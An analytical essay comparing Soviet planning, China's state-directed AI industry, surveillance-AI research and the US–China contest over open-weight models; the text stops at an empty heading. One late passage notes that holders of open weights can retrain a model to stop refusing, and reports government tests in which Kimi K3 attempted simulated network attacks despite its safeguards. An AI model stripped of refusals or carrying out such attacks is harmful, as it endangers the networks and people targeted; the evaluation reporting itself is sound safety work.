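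Copying left Soviet chips far behind because American chips improved so quickly. The number of transistors on a new chip doubled about every two years, a trend known as Moore's law. The CIA's 1985 report compares six American microprocessors with their Soviet counterparts, which appeared four to seven years later. If a copy takes six years, the number doubles three times in the meantime, so the newest American chips have eight times as many transistors as the copy. A country that only copies can shorten this delay by working faster, but it can never take the lead because each new copy has to follow an existing chip.

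Copying cannot be the whole explanation, because many non-communist countries also modelled their microprocessors on American ones, according to the CIA report. The report adds that Soviet engineers adapted the designs to their own factories and showed some ability to design chips themselves. Low output also slowed Soviet learning, since manufacturers that make many chips quickly find out which steps in the process spoil them. Companies outside the communist world shipped over 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet output was between a hundredth and a thousandth of that. The US Air Force and NASA were the first large customers for American chips. American firms also had a vast civilian market, as Miller points out in Freethink's *Why the USSR and China fell behind the US*, but the Soviet military never had a comparable consumer industry to share the cost of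 improving chips.

A plated-wire memory factory in Yerevan, Soviet Armenia, shows how little a purchased design could achieve by itself. A Japanese firm built the whole factory, supplied extensive documentation and handed it over in December 1976, the same year the firm stopped making that kind of memory itself. The factory had a rated capacity of 120 million bits a year. In its first eighteen months it produced fewer than eight million, less than a twentieth of that rate, which the CIA report attributes to the poor quality of Soviet metals. Hayek had written that even a highly mechanised plant depends on its surroundings for countless things it cannot make itself.

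### Why rockets and bombs were different

The same state launched the first satellite and matched American nuclear warheads. Theft helped with the bomb, as it did with chips. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Moscow’s Technology Parasites* reports that Soviet spies stole Western nuclear secrets after the war, and that Soviet engineers copied an entire American bomber and produced it as the Tu-4. But a stolen chip design is obsolete within a few years, far sooner than a bomb design, which remains useful for decades.

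Soviet planners could innovate as well as imitate. *The Farewell Dossier* (2008), an account of Soviet technological espionage, credits the space programme with originality in rocket engineering and identifies the weakness as turning laboratory results into reliable products. This counts against any simple version of Frey's view that centralised states scale up known technologies and decentralised ones discover new ones.

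Rocketry had an advantage over most of the planned economy because everyone could see whether a rocket worked, whereas a manager elsewhere could meet a quota with nails that nobody wanted. Much of the relevant knowledge was also scientific, a kind that Hayek had conceded experts might be able to gather in one place. The leaders wanted only a few rockets and could give their builders first claim on scarce materials, which works only when most projects do not have the same priority. In 1985 the CIA thought that the Soviet Union had enough computers for its important, low-volume projects, and expected everyone else to face shortages and delays.

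The advantage ended where weapons came to depend on mass-produced electronics. According to a Hoover Institution (2021) summary of a talk by Miller, the Soviet Union matched American missiles in power but not in accuracy, which required small, powerful chips in the nose of each missile. A 1983 American intelligence estimate in the CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II* put Soviet military technology about five years behind the West overall and up to fifteen years behind in some vital areas of computing. Miller believes that by then Soviet leaders were convinced they had lost the arms race.

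Developers of frontier AI can test whether a model proves a theorem or repairs a program, much as engineers can test a rocket. But the state of the art keeps advancing, as it did with chips, and progress depends on a long chain of suppliers.

### Whether AI changes the result

The historian Yuval Noah Harari argued in *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (2018) that AI could reverse the outcome of the Cold War. In his account, democracies did better in the twentieth century because they spread information and decisions among many people, at a time when nobody could process all the information in one place. AI can process enormous amounts of information centrally, and machine learning often improves with more data, so centralisation could change from a handicap for authoritarian states into an advantage. Harari's example is a government that makes all its citizens have their DNA sequenced and share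 their medical records, which would give it an advantage in genetic research over countries with strict privacy laws.

The computer scientist Kai-Fu Lee has made a similar point about quantity, calling data the new oil and China the new OPEC. In *Spirals of Delusion*, Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) cite Lee's remark but doubt that AI will make autocrats better informed. A model trained on what people say and do under a repressive government learns from their silence and flattery as well as their real behaviour. If officials act on its output, they produce new data that seem to confirm it. Democracies have biased data too, but people who find that a hiring algorithm discriminates against them can protest. In an autocracy, the same error may stay hidden, especially from the leaders.

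Whether Harari or Farrell and colleagues are right depends largely on the kind of data. Harari's example, DNA, suits a central database because it does not change when a ministry is going to read it, whereas factory managers change what they report. Sensors could show that the nail factory made 102 tonnes, and perhaps that the nails were too large, but they could not directly measure the 18 tonnes that its manager chose not to make. An AI model might infer the missing output by comparing the factory with others that have the same machines, which would expose a single manager who was holding back. If every manager were holding back, the model would estimate that such machines produce about 100 tonnes a year.

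AI has weakened Hayek's argument and the objections of Lange's other critics. Planners today have far more computing power than Lange imagined, though they would still have to decide what the economy should maximise. They also no longer depend entirely on tables of statistics, because a language model can read maintenance logs, complaints and delivery notes that no statistical office could have summarised. Some of the local detail that Hayek thought could never reach the centre now can. The problem of incentives remains, because people will distort what they report if their targets depend on it, and they have little reason to look for a better method if finding one means they are given a harder target.

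Rulers face a related difficulty when they use AI to find their opponents. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, points out that any predictive system needs a threshold for flagging people. If 1,000 people in a city of one million are planning a protest, a system that flags 90 percent of them and 1 percent of everyone else will flag 900 protesters and 9,990 people who had no such plans. Arresting them all may create new opponents, while a stricter threshold would miss more of the protesters. Better models reduce this trade-off but do not remove it.

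Even so, AI will not necessarily weaken autocracies. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Democracy Dies in Data Centers* predicts that it will concentrate political, economic and coercive power, partly by making surveillance cheaper and automating violence. A government could become much better at suppressing dissent while remaining badly informed about its economy. It might then survive mistakes that would once have brought it down, so a democratic rival could not safely assume that such a government would fall because of bad planning.

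A democracy that put its AI laboratories under one authority would also have trouble getting truthful reports from them. If next year's compute depended on this year's reported progress, each laboratory would have a reason to exaggerate its successes and play down its failures. Competitors and outside users could expose some of this, but only if they had access to the models, and a programme built to beat a foreign rival would probably be secret. Secrecy wasted effort in the Soviet computer industry, where the CIA found that engineers often duplicated one another's work because they did not know what other institutes were doing.

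## China's AI industry under state direction

China took the five-year plan from the Soviet Union, but its plans no longer tell each factory what to make. The government uses them to announce priorities and then makes it profitable for companies to follow. Charles Sun of the Yale School of Management describes this method in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a set of expert comments from a Stanford University project. Sun writes that officials change what is profitable so that firms follow the government's priorities before anyone formally requires it, rather than ordering them to build particular models or adopt particular chips.

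### Plans, money and permissions

In March 2026, China's legislature approved the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, a DigiChina contributor, counts 52 mentions of AI in it, up from six in the previous plan. Through AI Plus, the plan's main AI programme, the government wants to bring AI into ordinary use in industry, science, culture and public services. It aims to integrate AI into 90 percent of the economy by 2030, according to The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026). Artificial general intelligence, which American companies describe as close, appears in the plan only as something for researchers to explore.

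State investment funds and banks finance the industry. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society writes that some large banks aim to increase their loans to innovative companies by about 30 percent, and that loans to small and medium-sized technology firms had reached 3.63 trillion yuan by the end of 2025. Public procurement also favours Chinese suppliers. The finance ministry has proposed a 20 percent discount for domestic products when public bodies compare bids, so a Chinese server priced at 110,000 yuan would count as 88,000 and beat a foreign one priced at 100,000. Some data centres that use Chinese AI chips reportedly pay up to 50 percent less for electricity. Zhipu AI, a model developer, adapted its models to Chinese chips before the plan was final because it would otherwise have had little chance of winning large public contracts.

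The central government intervenes more directly in where companies and local authorities build data centres. It is also building a National Unified Computing Power Network, which sends work to data centres with spare capacity. Osaji adds in *China Is Running a Different AI Race* (2026) that a programme begun in 2022 moves heavy computing to western provinces, where energy is easier to obtain.

Companies register their generative AI services with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. China Daily reported 346 registered services in March 2025, and TechNode's *China’s generative AI user base hits 515 million, doubling in H1 2025* (2025) reported 538 by August. The state's technical standards treat departures from the party's account of events as a security risk, according to research cited in Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report* (2026). The group asked Kimi K3, a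 model that the Beijing company Moonshot released in July 2026, to assess Xi Jinping and to explain what happened on 4 June 1989, when the army crushed the Tiananmen protests. The model gave no real answer to either question. These rules matter a great deal to citizens, but they probably do little to weaken a model that writes software.

Elsewhere Chinese regulation is often permissive. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, writes in DigiChina's forum that regulators let some technologies develop until a concrete danger appears, and change the law in advance for others, in limited trial zones. Robotaxis now run in more than 20 Chinese cities, while only six American cities have allowed commercial service, although American companies began testing years earlier. Zhang thinks a hierarchical state can align laws, permits and local trials faster once it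 decides an industry is strategic, but that it gives up some of the protections that slower democratic procedures provide.

The plan's priority for the armed forces is what Chinese strategists call "intelligentised" warfare, which the defence publisher Janes links to AI and to unmanned and autonomous systems. The long-standing policy of military-civil fusion encourages the forces to use civilian technology. AI suits this policy well because software that tracks shoppers through a store can also track people near a military base. The ambition to use civilian technology is easier to establish than how much the forces buy from civilian AI companies.

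### What the centre leaves to others

Private companies build most of China's leading models, and their founders choose what to research. Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, has said publicly that he wants to create artificial general intelligence, although official policy stresses uses that bring benefits sooner.

The methods that made Chinese models cheap also came from companies. Osaji describes two common ones. In a "mixture of experts", only part of the model works on each input, so a model with 100 billion parameters might use 10 billion at a time and need far less computing. Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced, compresses what a model must keep in memory while it runs. Officials have pressed laboratories to use Chinese chips, but the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China Bulletin* (2026) notes that officials have not put the same pressure on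 training methods, even where foreign critics accuse the laboratories of distillation (training on a stronger model's outputs).

Provinces pursue their own strategies. According to Osaji, Beijing, Shanghai and Anhui, which have strong AI industries, try to lead in innovation, while provinces with weaker industries use AI to build ties abroad.

The new plan would give companies still more freedom. Ben Murphy, who manages translations of Chinese documents at Georgetown University, writes that a much larger share of scientific breakthroughs comes from state universities and institutes in China than in the United States, and that businesses often fail to use these breakthroughs. Under the plan, leading companies that work on state-funded projects will have more say over technical approaches, partners and spending. The plan has few details, and Murphy doubts that officials have worked out who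 will get which data or who will own the results.

China's direction of its AI industry resembles the American war economy of 1943 more than Soviet planning. The US government rationed a few scarce metals and left production methods to firms, and the Chinese government likewise concentrates on chips, electricity and data centre sites. The main difference is that the Chinese government also controls what content AI products may show users.

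### Police contracts and innovation

The best causal evidence on the Chinese system comes from facial recognition. A company that wins a police contract often gains access to police video, which it can use to train software that it also sells to shops. But the contract may keep its engineers too busy for commercial work. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, measured which effect is larger.

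Beraja and colleagues identified 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition firms and matched them with nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. They measured innovation by counting new software products and major upgrades, which firms have to register with a ministry. Firms that win police contracts are older and richer than those that do not, so the researchers compared only firms that had won one. They compared firms whose first contract came from an area with many surveillance cameras per person with firms whose first contract came from an area with few. Both groups gained money and official connections, but the first gained access to more video.

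After three years, firms with less video had released about 5.8 additional commercial products and firms with more video about 7.7, adjusted for lasting differences between firms and for trends common to all of them. The estimated effect of the extra data is therefore 1.9 products (95 percent confidence interval about 0.8 to 2.9), or 20.2 percent of the firms' commercial output before the contract. For government software, the difference was 2.9 products, or 51.9 percent.

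The two groups of firms were not diverging before they won their contracts. The result also held when Beraja and colleagues excluded Beijing and Shanghai, and when they excluded contracts in a firm's home province, where political connections should help most. One weakness is that the algorithm that sorted products by intended customer had a median accuracy of only 72 percent, though adjusting its settings did not change the findings.

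In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) then asked whether repression and innovation reinforce each other. They combined the contracts with news records of local unrest, which covered 9,267 episodes according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China’s authoritarian regime stay in control*. When unrest in an area rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much figures typically vary), the police bought about 0.2 standard deviations more facial recognition in the next quarter.

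Something else, such as rapid growth, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases. The researchers therefore used the weather to predict local unrest, because it affects whether people in one place join in when there is unrest elsewhere in China. Unrest predicted this way had a larger effect on purchases, of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

It is harder to tell whether facial-recognition AI then reduces protest, because police buy most of it where they expect trouble. The researchers examined how areas responded to weather that usually favours unrest. Where police had already bought one standard deviation more facial recognition, such weather had about a quarter less effect on unrest. Where they had also bought more cameras, the effect fell by at least half. Cameras without AI made no detectable difference, and neither did AI bought by public bodies such as banks, schools and hospitals.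 This second result counts against the idea that well-run local governments have both more technology and less unrest. The estimate for facial recognition alone is fairly imprecise, and in two of its four versions it is not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level.

The firms also benefited. Two years after receiving its first police contract following local unrest, a firm had produced about 10 more software products, an increase of 48.6 percent, and about five of these were commercial. It was also about three times as likely to start exporting. Firms without contracts did not seem to be worse off as a result.

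In a stricter test, the researchers compared these firms with others that won contracts from schools, banks and similar bodies in areas with similar levels of unrest. The police contracts still led to almost 10 more products. When the researchers also adjusted for firm size and contract value, the figure fell to about four and was no longer statistically significant, although it remained significant when they used unrest predicted from the weather. They say this adjustment is arguably too strict, because money is one of the ways a contract helps a firm.

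### From cameras to frontier models

For surveillance AI, the two studies are strong evidence against the old belief that autocracy must stifle innovation. Police demand gave firms data and customers, and the products helped the police prevent protest. A central authority can also collect video of faces without depending on honest reports from below, and dependence on such reports was the weak point of Soviet planning.

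Frontier language models need different inputs from software built for the police. Chinese police have street video that no company could gather alone, but no ministry has similar control over the text and computer code used to train language models. Frontier developers are also short of compute, which police contracts do not supply. Beraja and colleagues acknowledge that the new products were generally small inventions that did not shift the technological frontier. A firm can release many useful programs for shops and police stations without getting closer to a new way of training a general model.

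Both studies also compare firms within China, so they show that some contracts help more than others, but not how the same firms would have done in a country with fewer cameras and more secure property rights. Their mechanism is most likely to matter again where the state holds data nobody else has, such as health records and satellite images. The new plan includes national collections of training data, so Beijing may try to extend the benefit to other kinds of AI.

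### Waste and political risk

The central government took control of data-centre sites because earlier direction had gone wrong. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a consultancy, writes in the DigiChina forum that local governments had raced to build data centres to meet regional and national targets, often with little regard for electricity supply or demand. Like the manager of the Soviet nail factory, officials pursued the target rather than its purpose. Too many bad projects went ahead, as Sah and Stiglitz would expect when many people can each approve one. This kind of duplication brings few of the benefits of parallel research, because nobody learns a new method by building another half-empty data centre.

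Schaefer believes that central coordination can correct much of the waste. She thinks state intervention can improve the use of existing hardware, whereas advanced chipmaking is an engineering problem that officials can do little more to speed up. But subsidies can also push a whole industry in the wrong direction, and Sun asks what will happen if the technical bets behind them turn out to be unsound. If every firm adapts its models to the same Chinese chips because public contracts depend on it, a flaw in those chips will hold them all back, however fiercely they compete.

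Chinese founders face political risks that their American competitors largely escape. Jack Ma, who founded the internet company Alibaba, disappeared from public view for months after angering the Communist Party, which *AI-tocracy* describes as detention. Zhang writes that abrupt changes in regulation, such as the earlier crackdown on technology companies, can frighten investors and entrepreneurs. An ambitious engineer might respond by avoiding politically sensitive products or leaving the country.

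The risk may be smaller for firms whose work the party needs. Beraja and colleagues suggest that rulers who depend on AI for political control have a lasting reason to protect the property of its developers. This should reassure makers of surveillance software more than founders whose chatbots give millions of people a new source of political information.

### Inventing AI and spreading it

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes a different case against the Chinese system. He argues that a country gains economic power from a general technology mainly by diffusion, which means getting it into ordinary use in many industries. In an interview, *Is China Gaining Ground in Technology Diffusion?* (Kuo, 2025), he sums this up as the strength of the links between a country's Silicon Valleys and its Iowa Cities.

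*Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024), Ding's essay for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, cites the Soviet Union as a warning. By 1970 the Soviet Union spent a larger share of its national product on research than the United States did. A comparison of nine areas of technology ranked it best at pioneering innovations and worst at adopting them throughout the economy. Foreign observers had judged the country by its inventions and overestimated it.

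*China's Challenges and Capabilities in Human Capital for General-Purpose Technologies* (Ding, 2023) divides the indicators of a 2020 innovation index into those that concern invention and those that concern diffusion. On the invention indicators, such as the quality of top universities and the research spending of top firms, China's average world rank was 13.8, while the United States averaged 11.9. On the diffusion indicators, such as links between businesses and universities, China averaged 47.2 and the United States 26.9. Chinese companies had also been slow to adopt cloud computing, industrial robots and smart sensors. A United Nations agency ranked China 83rd for access to and use of information technology, 67 places below the United States.

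The figures are old, however, and some are only loosely related to use. The United Nations ranking dates from 2017. Ding compared the supply of ordinary AI engineers by counting universities with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference. The count for 2020–21 was 29 in China and 159 in the United States. A university can train competent engineers without publishing at such conferences, so the count may measure research better than diffusion.

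Chinese people have taken up AI very quickly. The country's official internet statistics office counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, twice as many as six months earlier, according to Xinhua's *China's generative AI users double to 515 mln* (2025). Huanqiu, a Chinese news site, reported that the number had reached 602 million by December, or 42.8 percent of the population. S&P Global's *China leads the charge in GenAI adoption in Asia-Pacific* (2026) reports a survey of internet users in which 89 percent of Chinese adults had used AI tools in the past year.

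Microsoft estimates that 15.4 percent of working-age people in China and 26.3 percent in the United States use generative AI, according to Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026). These estimates appear to describe the first half of 2025, when the Chinese count was much higher, at 36.5 percent. Microsoft starts from activity on Windows computers and adjusts for other devices, and Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that Microsoft's coverage of parts of China is limited. Still, The Wire China (2026), a business magazine, also judged early in 2026 that adoption was significantly lower in China than in the United States.

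The United States has the best models, but it also trails other countries in using AI. Its adoption rate had risen to 31.3 percent by the first quarter of 2026, which ranked 21st in Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), behind the United Arab Emirates at 70.1 percent and France at 47.8 percent.

User counts cannot settle the dispute, because Ding had already accepted that China spreads consumer technology such as mobile payments well. The dispute is about productive use by businesses, where the evidence is harder to compare. The consultancy Accenture found that 88 percent of Chinese firms that had piloted AI had moved beyond trials, up from 46 percent a year earlier. But very few had improved their financial results much, according to Yicai Global's *As Chinese Firms Crank Up AI Adoption ROI Remains Elusive*, and the 88 percent figure leaves out firms that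 never ran a pilot.

Estimates of AI use among American businesses depend heavily on the question asked and who answers it. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17 and 20 percent of businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, based on a survey of senior executives from about the same time, reports that 78 percent of American firms used it. The Chinese figure of 88 percent therefore cannot be meaningfully compared with either.

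China's low use of cloud computing gives some support to Ding's argument. Schaefer cites a Chinese state-backed think tank's estimate that the rate of cloud use is about 28 percent in China and 60 percent in the United States. China's rate is lower because its state companies and agencies have preferred to run their own machines. Robotaxis are evidence against Ding's argument. Ding's data no longer seem to describe how many Chinese people use AI, but nobody has yet shown that Chinese businesses are as good at using it as Chinese laboratories are at building it. Ding also limits the argument to long-term economic growth, so a state could fit it by spreading AI poorly through its economy and still build dangerous weapons with AI.

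### The gap with American models, and the chips

In late 2026 the best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) reports that in March, Chinese developers had made seven of the 28 most capable language models on a widely used index, which placed China second to the United States. This count measures how many strong models a country has. Analysts estimate the lag separately, by comparing the date when an American model first reached a given score with the date when a Chinese model matched it. The estimate depends on the test they choose and covers only models that companies have made public.

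Chinese companies lead on price. According to Osaji, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 cost about $1.71 per million tokens (fragments of text a model reads and writes) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cost about $11.25, though both companies have since released stronger models. Part of the difference comes from efficient design and cheap electricity, but a company can also set a low price to win customers.

American export controls have left Chinese companies short of advanced chips, so their lag is not a reliable measure of the effect of state direction. If better methods halved the compute needed to reach a given level of ability every eight months, a laboratory with a quarter of its rival's compute would reach each level 16 months later, even with equally good researchers. On these hypothetical numbers, a Chinese company in that position but only eight months behind would be doing better than its chip supply would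 suggest.

Other factors narrow the gap, and the government deserves no credit for them. A follower can read the leader's published research, avoid its failed experiments and train models on its outputs. A shortage of chips has also given Chinese engineers a strong reason to find efficient methods, which they might have neglected if chips had been plentiful.

Chinese policy also contributes to the chip shortage. The government presses companies to use Chinese chips, and state bodies that insist on having their own small data centres compete with AI developers for the limited supply. Anyone estimating how well the system works would have to separate the chips that the United States withholds from those that Chinese policy wastes or discourages firms from buying. That would require reliable figures on how much compute each Chinese laboratory has, which both the laboratories and the government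 have good reason to keep secret.

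## Open-weight models in the competition between the United States and China

The Chinese companies Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) let anyone download most of their leading AI models, even though the Chinese government tightly controls information. The American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their best models on servers they control and charge for access.

The United States has released more open models than China, but the contrast between them is in their leading models. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, counts 622 open American models and 337 open Chinese ones by 2025. However, China has had more open models than closed ones since 2023, while the United States has always had more closed ones.

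### What a release gives away

A company that publishes a model's weights gives up control over who runs the model, what they do with it and how they alter it, but it does not have to reveal how it made the model. Luong distinguishes open-weight models from fully open-source ones, whose developers also publish their code and training data, and notes that most models called open are only open-weight. Ai2, an American research institute, is an exception because it also publishes its training data (Ai2, 2026). Some companies publish some of this material. Moonshot, for example, released a technical report and three of its training tools with the weights of Kimi K3, according to *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026).

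Anyone who downloads an open-weight model for free still needs the hardware to run it. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), so just loading them requires about 20 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Most users will pay a hosting company instead. Moonshot's licence requires a hosting business whose corporate group takes in more than $20 million over 12 months to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Seven companies offered K3 on the day the weights came out, most of them at Moonshot's own price.

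Nobody can undo the release of an open-weight model. Moonshot could delete its files from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, but it could not reach the copies other people had already made. The developer of a closed model can fix a dangerous flaw on its own servers for every user at once, while the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a new version and hope that people switch.

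### From Llama to Kimi K3

Western companies led at first. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 open language models. At the start of the period it covers, developers mostly built on models from the French company Mistral. Meta's Llama 3 replaced them in 2024, and in August of that year 44 percent of new derivatives (modified versions that developers upload for others) were based on Meta's models.

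DeepSeek's V3 put China ahead in December 2024 on Arena, a site where people compare answers from two unnamed models. DeepSeek R1 followed on 20 January 2025. It had 671 billion parameters but used only 37 billion at a time, and its licence allowed free copying and broad reuse, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”* describes how Baidu and Moonshot, which had kept most of their models closed, then turned to open releases in the first half of 2025. Meta's Llama 4 came out that April and disappointed developers. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, Meta's share of open-model use fell from 37 percent in January to zero in August.

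Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later. It had 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as R1. Within a day it became the first Chinese model to top a leaderboard for designing web pages and apps, displacing Anthropic's Fable 5, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). It came second to Fable 5 in a test of multi-step office work.

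Tests by the American government show a larger gap. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading American models in April 2026, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. CAISI later judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2, probably the best open-weight model before K3, to be about as capable as an OpenAI model from December 2025.

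K3 also broke the pattern of open-weight models being cheap. Moonshot charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, which *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* contrasts sharply with R1's discount. At the launch, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) had suggested that K3 might match the best American systems at a fraction of the cost.

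### Why Chinese companies publish

An unknown company can build a reputation by releasing a free model. Luong writes that popular releases helped Moonshot and MiniMax attract engineers, investors and customers, and MiniMax's share price doubled on its first day of trading in Hong Kong. A Chinese company also gives up less revenue by releasing a model for free than an American one would, because Chinese customers are less willing to pay for software. Alibaba can recover the lost revenue if companies that adopt its free Qwen models rent its cloud servers to run them.

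Chip shortages give Chinese companies another reason to release open-weight models, because a company with few chips can reach many more users if those users run the model on their own machines. According to figures in Luong's paper, training xAI's Grok 4 took about 33 times as much computation as training Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

Open models give the Chinese state software that no foreign government can take away, and they spread AI through the economy faster. City and provincial governments in Beijing, Guangdong and Hangzhou have put millions into open-source AI. Open models also bring prestige. Two days after K3's launch, the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) advertised the model to foreign readers. Luong leaves open whether China prefers openness or is making the best of its chip shortage. K3's price and licence hint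 at the second explanation, since Moonshot began to charge more and restrict large hosts once it had a model that could compete on quality.

Openness should also make research cheaper, because a team that starts from a free model can try more ideas on the same budget. But the extra attempts help much less if they all depend on the same model. In February 2026, 69 percent of new derivative models on Hugging Face were based on Qwen, so a weakness in Qwen could spoil many projects at once.

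Luong expects a second benefit in factories, where small open models do jobs such as checking products for defects. This work produces data that isn't available online, which companies can use to improve the models. American export controls do little to stop this, because small models run on ordinary chips. The evidence so far is modest. One factory in Guangdong saved about $140,000 a year by using data from its cameras, and a founder of Z.ai complained in 2025 that China's good data were still "fragmented and scattered".

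### Downloads, derivatives and usage

Claims that Chinese models dominate the world rest on several different counts.

| Measure | What it counts | Result | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face downloads, November 2023 to March 2026 (Lambert and Brand) | Every request for a language model's files | China 1.15 billion, United States 723 million, Europe 163 million | How much anyone uses the model afterwards |
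| New derivatives, February 2026 (Lambert and Brand) | Modified versions that developers upload | China 70 percent | Versions that companies keep to themselves |
| OpenRouter tokens, January 2026 (Lambert and Brand) | Text that the month's ten most-used open models process | China 73 percent | Closed models, and everyone who does not use OpenRouter |

Download counts are a poor measure of how much a model is used. A test system that fetches a small model every night adds 365 downloads a year, while a bank that fetches a large model once and uses it to serve a million customers adds one. About three-quarters of the downloads are of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which suit automatic testing. Lambert and Brand acknowledge these problems but find that all the measures support the same conclusion. They also have a cause to promote, since they began collecting the data to argue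 for more investment in American open models.

Chinese models' share of downloads depends on which models researchers count. Their 1.15 billion downloads are 56 percent of Lambert and Brand's total, which covers only prominent language models. Hugging Face (2026) puts their share of the past year's downloads at 41 percent. On OpenRouter, Chinese open models accounted for about half of all use of open and closed models in mid-2026, up from less than a quarter a year earlier. But OpenRouter attracts developers who compare prices, while a company that uses only Claude or GPT can buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI.

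Companies' own figures call for more caution. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reports that Alibaba announced more than 3 billion downloads of its models in six months and over 300,000 derivatives. That is an average of more than 500 million downloads a month, whereas Lambert and Brand counted 154 million for Qwen in February. In research that summer, Hugging Face counted just over 150,000 Qwen derivatives, about half of Alibaba's figure.

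A partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz estimated that 80 percent of American start-ups build on Chinese models. Luong calls the estimate rough and reports no survey behind it. The firm also has a stake in how Washington treats free models, because the AI start-ups it invests in benefit from them. Airbnb runs customer-service chatbots on Qwen, which is better evidence that large American companies use Chinese models.

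### How African developers choose

In *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Munga (2026) argues that African developers who adopt Chinese models are choosing a product rather than a country. Munga's main example is Sunflower, a Ugandan language model that gives farmers weather forecasts and crop advice in more than 30 local languages.

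Sunflower's developers built it on Alibaba's Qwen 3. They had also tried models from Meta and Google, but Qwen understood Ugandan languages better, according to allAfrica's *Les modèles chinois bousculent les géants américains de l'IA sur le continent*. For newer work they turned to Gemma, Google's open-weight model. Munga says this is because Gemma's smaller versions cost about as much to train as Qwen 3 but need less compute to run. They also fit on a phone, and developers can train them to handle speech, which helps users who cannot read well.

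allAfrica adds a political reason. Sunflower gave answers about China's political system that favoured Beijing and avoided some sensitive questions, and this led its makers to use a Google model for another project. The two accounts are compatible, but they differ over how much a model's origin matters. Open weights let the developers retrain Sunflower, though they first had to notice the problem, and a team that tests its model on crop advice might never ask it about Chinese politics.

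Price matters most to many others. In an article that appeared in Arabic in Asharq Al-Awsat, Mozur, Satariano and colleagues report on JibuDocs, a Kenyan tool for searching about a million legal files. Its maker told them that building and maintaining it on Chinese models had cost about $25,000, and thought a service like Claude would have cost over $1 million. This is one founder's estimate, but even if it were ten times too high, the Chinese models would still be much cheaper. Curacel, a Nigerian insurance platform, uses Z.ai's GLM for routine classification and data extraction, and Western models for harder or more sensitive work.

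Local control is a further attraction. Lawrence Nderu, a Kenyan computer scientist, said in The Standard's *Kenya researchers push African ownership of Chinese AI models* that open weights let African teams keep sensitive data on their own servers. Those teams still need to obtain chips and servers. Chinese companies offer African developers free computing and engineering help, and the Atlantic Council's *In the battle of the AI stacks* predicts that finance, data centres and electricity will decide the contest in Africa more than the quality of the models. Some of the success of Chinese open-weight models there may therefore be due to the support offered with them.

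### The case for keeping weights closed

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but someone who has the weights can train a model further to stop refusing, without asking the developer. Developers of closed models also use separate programs to screen requests and can suspend suspicious accounts. A developer can't enforce these protections on a model that people download and run themselves.

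British and American government testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards failed to stop it from attempting cyberattacks, even without retraining (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In a simulated attack on a company's network, K3 got through 17 of 32 steps on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps. Given 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, those models gained full control of the target in 20 cases on average, while K3 never did.

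The results suggest that K3 would help attackers less than the best closed models would if their safeguards failed. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, and nobody was defending the simulated network. However, Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports that the British institute found open-weight models had moved closer to closed ones in cyber skills during the year. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models, but the institute made the measurement.

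The number of users also matters. Suppose that 1,000 groups can run a model and that each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of using it for a serious attack. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 percent. A society can accept this risk if the worst attack is a stolen database, but if the worst is an epidemic, careful behaviour by the other 999 groups does little to make the risk acceptable.

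Foreign armies can also use open-weight models. A licence can forbid military use, but an American developer cannot inspect a Chinese army laboratory to enforce it. This was a stronger argument against releasing American models when they were the best open-weight models available. The Chinese army has little need for Llama now that it has Kimi and Qwen, and a new American open-weight model would help it only where that model was better than the Chinese ones.

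### The case for publishing them

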